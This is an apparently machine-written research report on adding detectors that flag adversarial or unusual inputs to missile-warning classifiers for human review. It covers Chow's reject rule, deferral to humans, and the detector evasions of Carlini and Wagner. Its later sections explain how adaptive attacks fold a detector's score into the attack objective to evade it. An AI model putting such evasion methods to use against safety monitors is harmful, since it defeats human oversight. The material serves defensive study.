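# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs to nuclear warning classifiers as a fallback defense

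## What does it mean to flag a suspicious warning input for a human?

A warning classifier is a machine-learning model that labels sensor data as showing either a missile attack or something harmless. An adversary may be able to fool it by manipulating the data, and it can also fail without an adversary when the data look unlike anything in its training set. Researchers have found it hard to make classifiers label such inputs correctly. One fallback is to add a separate component, the detector, which looks for suspicious inputs, withholds the classifier's labels for them and sends them to a human. Nearly all the experiments on such detectors used public image datasets or computer-network traffic, so their results apply to missile warning only by analogy, and the analogy is sometimes loose.

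### The warning chain

The first sensors in the American warning system are infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. According to Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, they pick up a launch within seconds and follow the missile while its engines burn. Once the missile comes over the horizon, radars track it independently. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that cover the polar routes, and others in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. Infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, so a fault or natural oddity that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other. Requiring evidence from both is called dual phenomenology.

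People then assess the data. A system at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado collates the satellite and ground sensor data (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). Analysts at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, try to confirm the warning and pass it upward if they judge it reliable. According to Rautenbach's *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022), this whole process takes a few minutes. Leaders join through a series of conference calls. In Hays's account, the early calls are for assessing the warning data, later ones for coordinating a response as the evidence of a launch gets stronger, and the last ones for overseeing the sending of orders.

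The missile's flight time limits how long a human has to review a flagged input. Sankaran puts the time from launch to impact at 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. Hays gives as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) considers a 30-minute case in which the launch sequence for a counterstrike takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, reaching the president and deciding. The operator in its fictional opening scene has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and report it.

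A classifier could sit at several points along this chain. Close to a satellite or radar, it would label a single heat source or track. Further up, where the data streams meet, it would label the combined picture or take over part of the work NORAD's analysts now do, which Rautenbach thinks is feasible. A classifier that reads one sensor's data leaves the other sensor as an independent check on its mistakes, while one that merges both streams into a single label could weaken the independence that dual phenomenology is meant to provide.

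Warning systems sorted inputs automatically before machine learning. Hays notes that the early radars filtered cluttered returns by machine, and that the infrared satellites of the 1970s used automated signature recognition to separate missile plumes from the background. A machine-learning classifier instead uses training data to learn how to tell a missile from a cloud. Nobody writes the rule down, so it is hard to predict how the classifier will behave on data far from the training set.

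### What is public about machine learning in warning

The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command system, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The warning sensors are among them. In September 2025 a squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for the missile-warning satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* credits the software with gains in speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience, but these gains are not evidence for or against machine learning.

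Official statements include AI in this renewal but give little detail. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government, recommended that AI assist in "early warning, early launch detection, and multi-sensor fusion". Tamburrini (2023) examines this passage at length in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays goes a little further, writing that AI is "already being explored" to integrate sensor data and separate real threats from space debris or solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in clutter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment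 Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* expects AI to be integrated first into early-warning sensors and decision aids.

All of this is intention, experiment or forecast. Public sources do not show whether any country, including the United States, now uses a trained classifier to label live missile-warning data. Tamburrini repeats an earlier analyst's complaint that the lack of declassified information makes the pros and cons difficult to assess. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms-control official at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret".

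There is even less evidence about the other nuclear powers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought it likely that Russia and China, like the United States, would explore nuclear uses of AI, but they based this on motives rather than evidence of an existing system. China deserves the closest attention because congressional testimony by Gebara (2026) describes a Chinese shift toward a "launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture", and a state that plans to fire before the first warhead lands depends more on accurate warning data than one that plans to wait.

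Several governments have promised human control, mostly over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a person involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, and Presidents Biden and Xi issued a simpler joint statement in 2024. Chris McGuire, another former US official, told ChinaTalk that people often misread such language as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, and that he expects AI to be "hugely beneficial to our early warning systems". The word "informing" in the US text seems to put a human somewhere between a warning classifier and the president, but it doesn't specify what that person would see, which could include a flag on a suspicious input.

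### Two kinds of trouble

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Tamburrini recounts cases in which researchers made image classifiers mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a model turtle for a rifle, through changes a person would hardly notice. Another group used a cheap projector to change the lighting on a stop sign, and the classifier read it as a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. None of these experiments involved a military sensor, but Tamburrini argues that the weakness is inherent in deep learning and that no patch for it exists.

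To study such attacks, researchers have to say how much the attacker may change. They write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and d for some measure of distance between them, and require that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. In image experiments it might mean that no pixel's brightness changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 256. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and results that depend on it don't apply to an attacker who exceeds it. For an infrared satellite or a radar, it is unclear which distance measure is right, because an adversary would have to act on the physical scene or break into the data stream, and neither has a natural limit per pixel.

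An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained, whether or not anyone intended it. Missile warning systems should encounter many of these. Real launches are rare, so developers have to supplement the training data with simulations. Falcone and colleagues point out that these simulations depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles, which may be wrong. Their example is a model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. Natural conditions can also produce OOD inputs, such as the sunlight on clouds that a Soviet warning system misidentified as missile engines in 1983. Sensors change too. The Space Development Agency plans to contract for a new batch of missile-tracking satellites every two years, with updated technology, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Ordinary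 scenes from the new batch might be OOD for a classifier trained on the old one.

Some deceptions fall under neither heading. Falcone and colleagues use "spoofing" for the injection of false data into a warning system, either to hide real missiles or to invent fake ones. They expect a nuclear peer to be more interested in hiding missiles, and a terrorist group or lesser power in inventing them. A detector that looks for unusual inputs might catch a crude fake, which would probably look odd, but it would miss one that faithfully resembled a real launch. The defence against that kind of fake is the second kind of sensor.

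### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors work by giving each input a number, s(x), that is meant to be high when something is wrong. The number may come from the raw input, from the classifier's internal calculations or from how confident the classifier is in its answer. The operators choose a threshold τ, and the rule is then

flag x if s(x) > τ; otherwise pass on the classifier's label.

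To flag an input is to withhold the automatic verdict and send the input to a human. Flagging is a special case of giving no label, called abstention, which has its own theory.

Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated or OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold pushes both up and raising it pushes both down, so a detection rate quoted without its false-positive rate means very little. (A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.)

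Because attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make almost all flags false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one input in a million is manipulated, and that a detector flags 95% of manipulated inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 10,000 flags per million inputs, and on average just under one of those would be for a manipulated input. Reviewers would learn from experience not to worry about flags.

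Operators can estimate the false-positive rate from their own records, as long as future ordinary data resemble past data. They can't estimate the detection rate for attacks this way, because the attacker chooses the inputs and, as far as their knowledge allows, will pick ones that the detector misses.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker does not know there is a detector and tries only to fool the classifier. High detection rates are easiest to report in this setting, because the attacker has no reason to remove any trace the attack leaves in the detector's score.

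An attacker one level up knows the detector's design, and perhaps what kind of data it was trained on, but does not have its parameters, the numbers that training produced. They can build a similar detector, develop an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the original. Attacks on machine-learning models often transfer this way, though not reliably.

At the highest level, the attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and can calculate exactly what each will output. The attacker then searches for an altered input x′ that stays within the budget ε, that the classifier mislabels, and whose score s(x′) is at or below τ. An attack that takes the detector into account, at this level or the one below, is called an adaptive attack.

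A nuclear warning system could face attackers above the lowest level even though its software is secret. Secrecy helps, since an attacker who cannot run trial inputs through the real system has a harder job. But the plausible attackers include states with large intelligence services, and Falcone and colleagues list compromised hardware and software from suppliers as one of the two cyber risks to nuclear command that policy circles routinely discuss. A supplier that can leak a component can also leak a model's parameters, so the cautious assumption is that the attacker may have them. The attacker would still need a way to get the altered data in front of the classifier.

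### One input, followed through

When an infrared satellite registers a bright, moving source of heat, ground software turns the signal into a track, which is a record of position and brightness over time. The track is the input to both the classifier, which gives it a label, and the detector, which gives it a score.

If the score is at or below the threshold, the label goes forward automatically, but it doesn't trigger a launch. In the American chain, a crew would still assess the warning and radars would still search for the missile. But the crew would start from the label, and people tend to trust a machine's label more than they should. In the scene Falcone and colleagues imagine, the new software has cut the operator off from the raw data, so he has nothing to check the label against.

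If the score is above the threshold, the crew gets a flag instead of a label, ideally with the track and some indication of what looked odd. A flagged alarm may still be real. The cause could be a missile of an unfamiliar type or an attack that someone tried to disguise, but it could also be a reflection off a cloud or a failing sensor. The crew has to work out which, and radars may soon add evidence if there is anything to detect.

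Flagging is appealing because a warning classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can label a harmless event as an attack, which may start the sequence of conference calls on false grounds, or label an attack as harmless, which loses minutes that can't be recovered. When the detector works, it refers both kinds of case to a human, so nobody has to build a classifier that gets the hard cases right.

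The scheme also seems to answer an objection that Tamburrini raises against AI in early warning. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, humans must check the classifier's answers carefully, which may use up the time the classifier was supposed to save. With a detector, the crew could concentrate on the flagged inputs and move quickly through the rest. But that saves time only if the crew checks unflagged labels less carefully, and an attack that gets past the detector would then meet less scrutiny than it would with no detector. The argument for flagging therefore depends heavily on how often the detector misses.

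### Who has proposed it

Several people have proposed similar ideas, but their proposals differ from one another and from the scheme above. The 2021 commission wanted AI "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections", which would use AI to check the sensors without adding a check on the AI. Hays calls "early warning data fusion and anomaly detection" a promising area, but he seems to mean unusual events in the world, such as an unexplained heat source, rather than inputs that a classifier cannot handle. Admiral Richard Correll, the present head of Strategic Command, has spoken of AI that can "flag signs of change" for intelligence analysts, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Such AI would alert a human, but as part of intelligence work and without withholding anything.

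Sankaran comes closest to proposing a flag for suspicious inputs, with an algorithm that would generate arguments during a crisis that an alert is false. It "could verify the authenticity of an alert from other diverse perspectives", and its developers would train it on past false alarms and failures of warning systems. But the algorithm is designed to support one conclusion, whereas a flag would indicate only that the classifier's output should not be relied on. There are also few past false alarms to train on, and the next one may not resemble them.

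*The AI Challenge*, a less authoritative source from the defence market analysis firm Forecast International, covers missile defence. Its requirements for an AI that identifies missiles include "a means of rating its confidence in the identification", back-ups and fail-safes. A confidence rating with a threshold would be a simple detector.

Flagging a suspicious input means that a detector withholds the warning classifier's verdict on it and hands the input to the crew. None of these authors proposes this full arrangement. It comes from general machine-learning research, and applying it to nuclear warning is an inference from that research. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, makes "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions the first of his five principles for AI in this field, and flagging fits it well enough, at least in theory.

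## When is it better to abstain than to classify?

Handing an input to a human takes time, but giving it the wrong label may do far more harm. Chow (1957), who was working on machines that read characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he published the rule now called Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any set of losses. Under this rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from the best available label exceeds the loss from abstaining.

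### Chow's rule with three costs

A warning classifier has only two labels, so the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the input shows an attack, given everything in the input. Let M be the cost of a missed attack, F the cost of a false attack verdict and R the cost of referring the input to a human. Correct labels cost nothing. The label "harmless" then has an expected cost of pM, and the label "attack" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The system should refer the input when both of these are higher than R:

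pM > R and (1 − p)F > R,

which is the same as

R/M < p < 1 − R/F.

The table applies this to some made-up costs. Only the ratios between them matter.

| Missed attack (M) | False attack verdict (F) | Referral (R) | Refer when p lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% and 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% and 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | never |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1% and 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2% and 80% |

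The first two rows might describe the same crew in a quiet hour and a busy one. Suppose an input has a 15% chance of being an attack, and calling it harmless has an expected loss of 15. The system refers the input in the quiet hour, when a referral has a loss of 1, but passes it as harmless in the busy hour, when a referral has a loss of 20. Passing it is the correct decision given these losses, but it means that nobody reviews an input with a 15% chance of being an attack.

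In the third row, a referral has the same expected loss as a coin toss between the two labels, so there is no reason to refer anything. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, gives the standard form of this limit, which is that rejection must have a loss below 0.5 if an error has a loss of 1. When the two kinds of error have different losses, referral is worthwhile at some probabilities only if R is below MF/(M + F).

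The more harmful a missed attack is, the lower the probability of attack at which the classifier should still abstain and refer the input to the crew. If a missed attack is a million times as bad as a referral, the crew should see every input with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. Taken at face value, the stakes in missile warning would justify a very large number of referrals, but that many would keep the crew constantly busy and make each referral more harmful.

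### Setting a limit on errors or workload

Chow's rule requires a number for how bad a referral is relative to an error, and Franc and colleagues point out that this number is hard to set when the two are measured in different units. In missile warning, errors might be measured in destroyed cities and referrals in minutes of a crew's attention.

Selective classification lets operators decide when a system should abstain without specifying the loss from each abstention. It describes a system by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it labels, and its selective risk, which is the average loss from errors among those inputs. Operators can cap the risk and label as many inputs as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same kind of system as Chow's rule, which finds the label with the lowest expected loss for each input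 and abstains when that loss is above a cutoff. (Inputs exactly at the cutoff sometimes need a random choice.) Operators who decide that the crew can take 1% of inputs have therefore implicitly set a loss for each referral.

The risk has to weight each error by the harm it would cause. If one input in a million shows an attack, a classifier that labels everything "harmless" has an error rate of 0.0001% with full coverage. It would miss every attack and still meet almost any target based only on the error rate.

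Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from the reviewers' workload. Their system sets two cutoffs on the classifier's probability, p, and sends inputs between them to a human. If all errors are equally bad, reviewing an input prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, so reviewers with limited time should take the inputs closest to 50%. They mention that some errors may be worse than others but leave this for later work. If p is the probability of an attack, M the harm from a missed attack and F the harm from a false alarm, review prevents an average harm equal to the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, which is largest at p = F/(M + F). If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that is about 9%, so an overworked crew should first review inputs near 9%, even though the classifier rates them as probably harmless.

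### When the human does better

Muric and Minton assume that the reviewer is always right. If the crew makes mistakes, the penalty for a referral has to include them. Suppose the time a review takes carries a penalty of 1, any error carries a penalty of 100, and the crew gets 5% of referred inputs wrong. The expected penalty for a referral is then 1 + 5 = 6, and referring is better than classifying when the probability of an attack is between 6% and 94%. If the crew gets 30% wrong, the expected penalty is 31 and the range shrinks to 31%–69%.

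This calculation unrealistically assumes that the crew has the same error rate on every input. Learning to defer drops that assumption. The system learns from past human answers as well as correct labels, and estimates for each input whether the human is more likely than the model to be right. If the model is likely to misclassify an input but people are even more likely to, the input stays with the model, whereas Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for referral would send it to the human.

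*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) measures how much deferring to humans helps by comparing their accuracy on the deferred inputs with the accuracy the model would have had. It covers one synthetic dataset and four real ones: everyday images, hate speech, chest X-rays and galaxies. When the best system for each dataset deferred a tenth of the inputs, the humans beat the model on those inputs by about 27 percentage points for everyday images and 30 for hate speech. When the humans took every input, their advantage was only about 2 points on either dataset, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right inputs to defer.

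Galaxy classification was an exception. The model was better than the humans, and deferring 10% or 20% of the inputs gave no statistically reliable gain. Deferring more than 30% seemed to make the answers worse. On the X-rays, deferral clearly helped for men, but Palomba and colleagues found no significant effect for women. A good average could hide a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar missiles.

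A warning crew may have access to more information than the classifier, an advantage that these experiments did not test. A classifier that reads only the infrared track has to answer from that track, while the crew can wait for radar. Learning to defer can account for this, since its definitions allow the human to have information that the model lacks. But to train such a system, developers would need records of how crews judged both real and false attacks, and there are no real attacks to record.

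### Adding an attacker

Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when its confidence is low, but an attacker can often make a classifier assign high confidence to the wrong answer. If the classifier gives an altered launch a 0.1% probability of being an attack, the system in the first row of the table labels it harmless instead of referring it. Researchers have therefore had to work out what purpose abstention serves when an attacker chooses the inputs.

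Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argue that the right label for an attacked input is sometimes worthless. They describe two ways in which such an input can reach a classifier. In one, an adversary intercepts an honest person's image and alters it. The honest person still wants the right answer, so a correct label is useful if it gets back to them. In the other, the adversary supplies the image and is the only one waiting for the answer, so it is better to detect the attack and give none. They add that detection is valuable even where a correct label would be useful, because it can set off a cautious response. A self-driving car could pull over, and a hospital could take a new scan. Their proposed system therefore looks for an attack first and classifies only if it finds none. (Theorists have since tied the difficulty of detecting attacks more closely to that of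 labelling them correctly.)

Missile warning operators need to know whether missiles are coming even if an adversary produced the whole scene, so the argument for abstaining because any label would be worthless mostly fails here. The argument for abstaining when a cautious response is available partly applies. Operators can check radar, much as a doctor can order a new scan, and evidence of tampering is useful whatever the correct label is. But a warning crew has no safe fallback like a self-driving car's option to pull over. Waiting protects against a false alarm but uses up the time to respond to a real attack.

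Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, turned the idea into two error measures. Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the system mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which an attacker can find an altered version, within the perturbation budget ε, that the system mislabels without abstaining. They then minimise

natural error + λ × adversarial error,

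where a larger λ puts more weight on attacks. A system that always abstains has no adversarial error and 100% natural error.

Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest method is to abstain on every input within a distance γ of the boundary between two labels. Suppose the attacker can move an input up to 8 units and γ is 3. A successful attack must push the input across the boundary and at least 3 units further, so only correctly labelled inputs that start within about 5 units of the boundary are at risk, rather than those within 8. However, the system also abstains on ordinary inputs within 3 units of the boundary. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is infeasible for deep networks, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimate it by attacking each incoming input themselves, and abstain if the label changes. If their attack is weaker than the adversary's, they will sometimes judge an input to be safely far from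 the boundary when it isn't. They also trained a network to learn the labels and the abstain region together, and report that it made fewer errors of both kinds than the buffer method on images of digits and everyday objects.

Their measure does not penalize abstaining on an altered input. That is reasonable if a flag defeats the attack, but less so if the crew loses minutes on every flag. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) do penalize abstentions that the attacker causes.

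### More robustness, more referrals

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that a trade-off of this kind exists for two-label problems wherever the abstain region lies. In their proof, they keep the boundary between the labels fixed and enlarge the abstain region. The system then abstains on some ordinary inputs it used to label correctly, which counts as an error, so the error on ordinary inputs rises. It also abstains on some altered inputs it used to mislabel, so the adversarial error falls. In a test on handwritten digits, they raised the confidence that four classifiers needed before giving a label, and the two errors moved in opposite directions for all four.

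The error on ordinary inputs rises only because the system abstains more often. It doesn't mislabel more inputs, so the theorem is a problem only if referrals are burdensome.

The theorem is also limited to comparing an abstain region with a larger one that contains it, so it doesn't cover two regions of different shapes. In a one-dimensional example, Al Makdah and colleagues show that a well-chosen region gives a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one with the same error on ordinary inputs, so the region is still worth designing carefully.

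A more serious limit for missile warning is that the proof assumes the attacker's behaviour stays the same as the abstain region grows. A real attacker would look for other inputs that the system accepts and mislabels. Under Laidlaw and Feizi's worst-case measure, a larger abstain region never makes it easier for the attacker to get a wrong label accepted, but it may not make it harder either. If the attacker can still produce such an input, the operators have more referrals to handle and have stopped no attacks.

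### An attacker who responds to the rule

Strategic classification studies this kind of response as a game in which an operator announces a rule, and people who want a favourable label then change how they look, which takes effort or resources. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) added abstention to the game. In its model, people can change their appearance but not what they really are, and they gain only from a favourable label that the operator accepts. This reasonably describes a state that wants a warning classifier to label its missiles harmless.

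Their main result is that the option to abstain never leaves the operator worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining, as long as the operator uses the option optimally. The proof is that never abstaining is one possible policy and gives the same outcome as not having the option, so the optimal policy must be at least as good. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of optimal use.

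Their one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of abstention range matters. True values are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and only people above zero deserve the favourable label. Suppose each person can shift their apparent value by at most 1, and the operator's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0.4 for abstaining. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to zero and gets the favourable label, so the operator's average loss is 0.25. If the operator abstains on values between −1 and 1, nobody below zero can reach the accepted range, and the average loss falls to 0.1. If the operator abstains on everything between −2 and 2, the average loss rises to 0.3, which is worse than never abstaining.

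The operator needs to know how difficult manipulation is in order to choose the best policy. When it is difficult enough, abstention deters people who don't deserve the favourable label from manipulating their inputs. When it is very easy, abstention doesn't reduce the operator's loss, and manipulation can increase. Alkarmi and colleagues also find that an operator who expects manipulation should abstain at least as often as one who doesn't, and in their simulations the best policy was to abstain more.

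Missile warning is hard to place on this scale. Disguising a rocket's exhaust from a satellite may be very expensive, while altering data after breaking into the ground software may cost almost nothing per input. The deterrent effect also depends on a flag being worth nothing to the attacker, but a state that benefits from delay might be content with a flag on its real launch.

### Do the assumptions hold in missile warning?

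Nobody can put reliable numbers on M and F, because both depend on what happens after the label. A missed attack does more harm to a country that plans to launch on warning. A false attack verdict does little harm if the crew dismisses it within a minute, but it could lead to nuclear war if it reaches a president who believes it. The uncertainty matters most at the lower end of the abstention range. If a missed attack could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times as harmful as a referral, the lower limit could be anywhere from 1% to 0.01%. Since nearly all inputs are harmless and should have very low attack probabilities, that difference could determine whether the crew gets a few referrals or far too many.

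The cost of a referral won't be stable either. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost can differ from input to input, which could reflect, for example, the shorter flight time of a submarine-launched missile. But in practice, the cost of one referral also depends on how many others are waiting for the crew. Operators can narrow the referral range when the queue grows, which lets riskier inputs through, or keep it fixed, which makes the queue even longer. An adversary who can lengthen the queue benefits either way.

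The assumption that the human is right more often than the classifier is plausible when radar evidence arrives in time, but doubtful when it doesn't. None of these studies tested warning crews. The inputs passed to the crew would also be the unusual ones, where their training and experience help least.

The weakest part of Chow's rule is probably its assumption that p is correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls the rule inappropriate when the system has to estimate its confidence from data, as every trained classifier does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. Separate thresholds might help a warning classifier, but setting them would still require data.

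Classifiers are usually required to be calibrated, meaning that of the inputs given a 95% chance of being an attack, about 95% are attacks. With no real attacks to train on, developers would have to use test launches and simulations, in which missiles are much more common than in real life. Suppose they train a classifier on data in which half the inputs are attacks, and it gives a new input a 99% probability. If the true rate of attacks is one in a million, the correct probability for that input is about 0.01%. If a crisis raises the rate to one in a thousand, the correct probability is about 9%. With the costs in the first row of the table, the system should pass the input as harmless in peacetime but refer the same input in the crisis. Someone therefore has to estimate the rate of attacks without any data on it.

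Operators can check low probabilities of attack more easily than high ones because they have many harmless inputs. By a common rule of thumb, about 300 inputs in a row without an attack support the claim that fewer than 1% of such inputs are attacks, and about 3 million support a claim of fewer than one in a million. There is no similar record for testing a 99% probability of attack. An automatic "attack" verdict is therefore hard to justify under Chow's rule, and it would be safer to send every such verdict to the crew, who in the American system would assess it anyway. Abstention then matters mainly for inputs that the classifier would otherwise label harmless.

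If an attacker makes a launch resemble harmless inputs, the classifier will assign a low probability to a launch. Even a long record of harmless inputs gives no protection against this, so a detector has to find some other trace of the manipulation.

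## How were the first ten detectors built and defeated?

By 2017, researchers had published many defences meant to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, and most had failed. Some researchers turned to detecting the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose this approach, and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

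The experiments used two collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Neither resembles an infrared track of a missile, so the numerical results do not apply to missile warning, though the reasons the detectors failed could.

Carlini and Wagner let the attacker change each image as much as necessary and measured the average distortion, rather than fixing a perturbation budget and counting successful attacks. Distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Attacks on an unprotected digit classifier needed an average distortion of 2.05. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to turning about four pixels from black to white, or changing all 784 pixels by about 7% of the brightness range. A useful detector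 would stop the attack or force the distortion up until the image looked obviously wrong.

### Adding the detector to the attack

The attack starts from an ordinary image and changes it in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a total penalty. To make it adaptive, the attacker adds a penalty for being detected. The attack then searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × [L(x′) + M(x′)].

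The first term is the square of the distortion. L is large when the classifier is far from giving the label the attacker wants, and M is large when the detector is far from accepting the image. The number c sets the weight of L and M relative to the distortion. If c is too low, the search barely changes the image and fools neither the classifier nor the detector. If c is too high, the search ends with an image far from the original. The attacker finds a good value by trial and error.

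Choosing L and M is difficult, and a poor choice can make a detector look much stronger than it is. A detector's yes-or-no answer doesn't show which way the search should move, so the attacker needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the image gets closer to being accepted. The penalties must also stay within a moderate range, because no single value of c works if one of them varies by several orders of magnitude.

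Carlini and Wagner tested most of the detectors first against an attacker who did not know about them, then against one who knew all their parameters. Even the unaware attacker used this slow, many-step search, whereas most of the original papers used weaker attacks. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. Another changes only a few influential pixels.

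### Second networks trained to spot attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a neural network to recognise attacked images from many examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it, and then trained a new one on both the original images and the attacked ones, with "adversarial" as an eleventh label alongside the ten digits.

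They expected this to work because, they argued, adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, or the classifier would label them correctly. But this argument shows at most that a difference exists, not that a detector can find it in a single image or that it stays the same when the attacker changes methods. In their tests, a classifier trained only on one-step attacks caught 9.6% of few-pixel attacks, although training on few-pixel attacks did help against one-step attacks.

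Carlini and Wagner trained the extra label on examples from their own stronger attack. On MNIST, it then caught 98.5% of new attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector. The classifier labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked. On CIFAR-10, which Grosse and colleagues had not claimed to cover, it caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of clean inputs.

An attacker who knew about the extra "adversarial" label could evade it with almost no additional effort. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual search on the new classifier with a digit as the target, so the search avoided "adversarial" in the same way as any other non-target label. It succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues had written that an arms race between attackers and defenders was not inevitable. They later added a footnote conceding that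 such attacks defeat their approach, though the attacks require more computation.

Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to sort images into ordinary and attacked. On MNIST, it caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated it by combining the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven outputs, in which the eleventh is the highest exactly when the detector would flag the image. They then attacked this function as a single classifier. The attack again succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.31.

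Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, came closest to the fallback this report considers. They wanted a detector that would let a partly autonomous system stop, ask for human intervention and warn that someone might be manipulating it. Their detector took the classifier's internal calculations as input, rather than the image. They reasoned that attacks push an image away from ordinary data in particular directions, towards a boundary between labels, and that a small network might learn to recognise those directions.

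They also tested their own adaptive attack, which was unusual at the time. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30% while bringing the detector's accuracy close to 50%, which is what guessing would give on their even mix of ordinary and attacked images. They then retrained the detector against a constantly updated stream of such attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 70%.

Carlini and Wagner's copy of this detector caught 99% of the weaker attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of their stronger attacks, which were still made without knowledge of the detector, and had a false-positive rate of 28%. In a warning system, that rate would mean 280,000 flags for every million ordinary inputs, so the detector had failed even before anyone tried to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade it, they defeated it completely. The average distortion rose by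 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

Carlini and Wagner say they trained their copy the same way as Gong's, on a fixed set of attacks. Their result therefore doesn't directly refute the retrained version, but 70% accuracy against one adaptive attack wasn't strong evidence for that version.

These detectors also depended on the strength of the attacks they were trained on. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a network trained on attacks with one perturbation budget could not detect attacks with another, especially a smaller one. Metzen and colleagues found the same weakness, but their detectors transferred reasonably well from smaller budgets to larger ones.

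### Principal components and the blank border

Other researchers looked for a statistical trace that attacks leave in the image. Principal-component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ranked by how much of the variation across the training images they capture. The first patterns capture most of it, and the last capture almost none.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial examples contain abnormal amounts of the last principal components, the patterns that vary least across ordinary images. Their detector divided the amount of each component in an image by that component's usual spread, then used the variance of the results for the last components as the image's score. The score perfectly separated one-step attacks from ordinary images on three datasets. On MNIST, every attacked image scored more than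 10 billion standard deviations from the average ordinary image.

They also tried to evade their own detector by restricting the attack to images with typical scores. The attack produced no adversarial digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried, but they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

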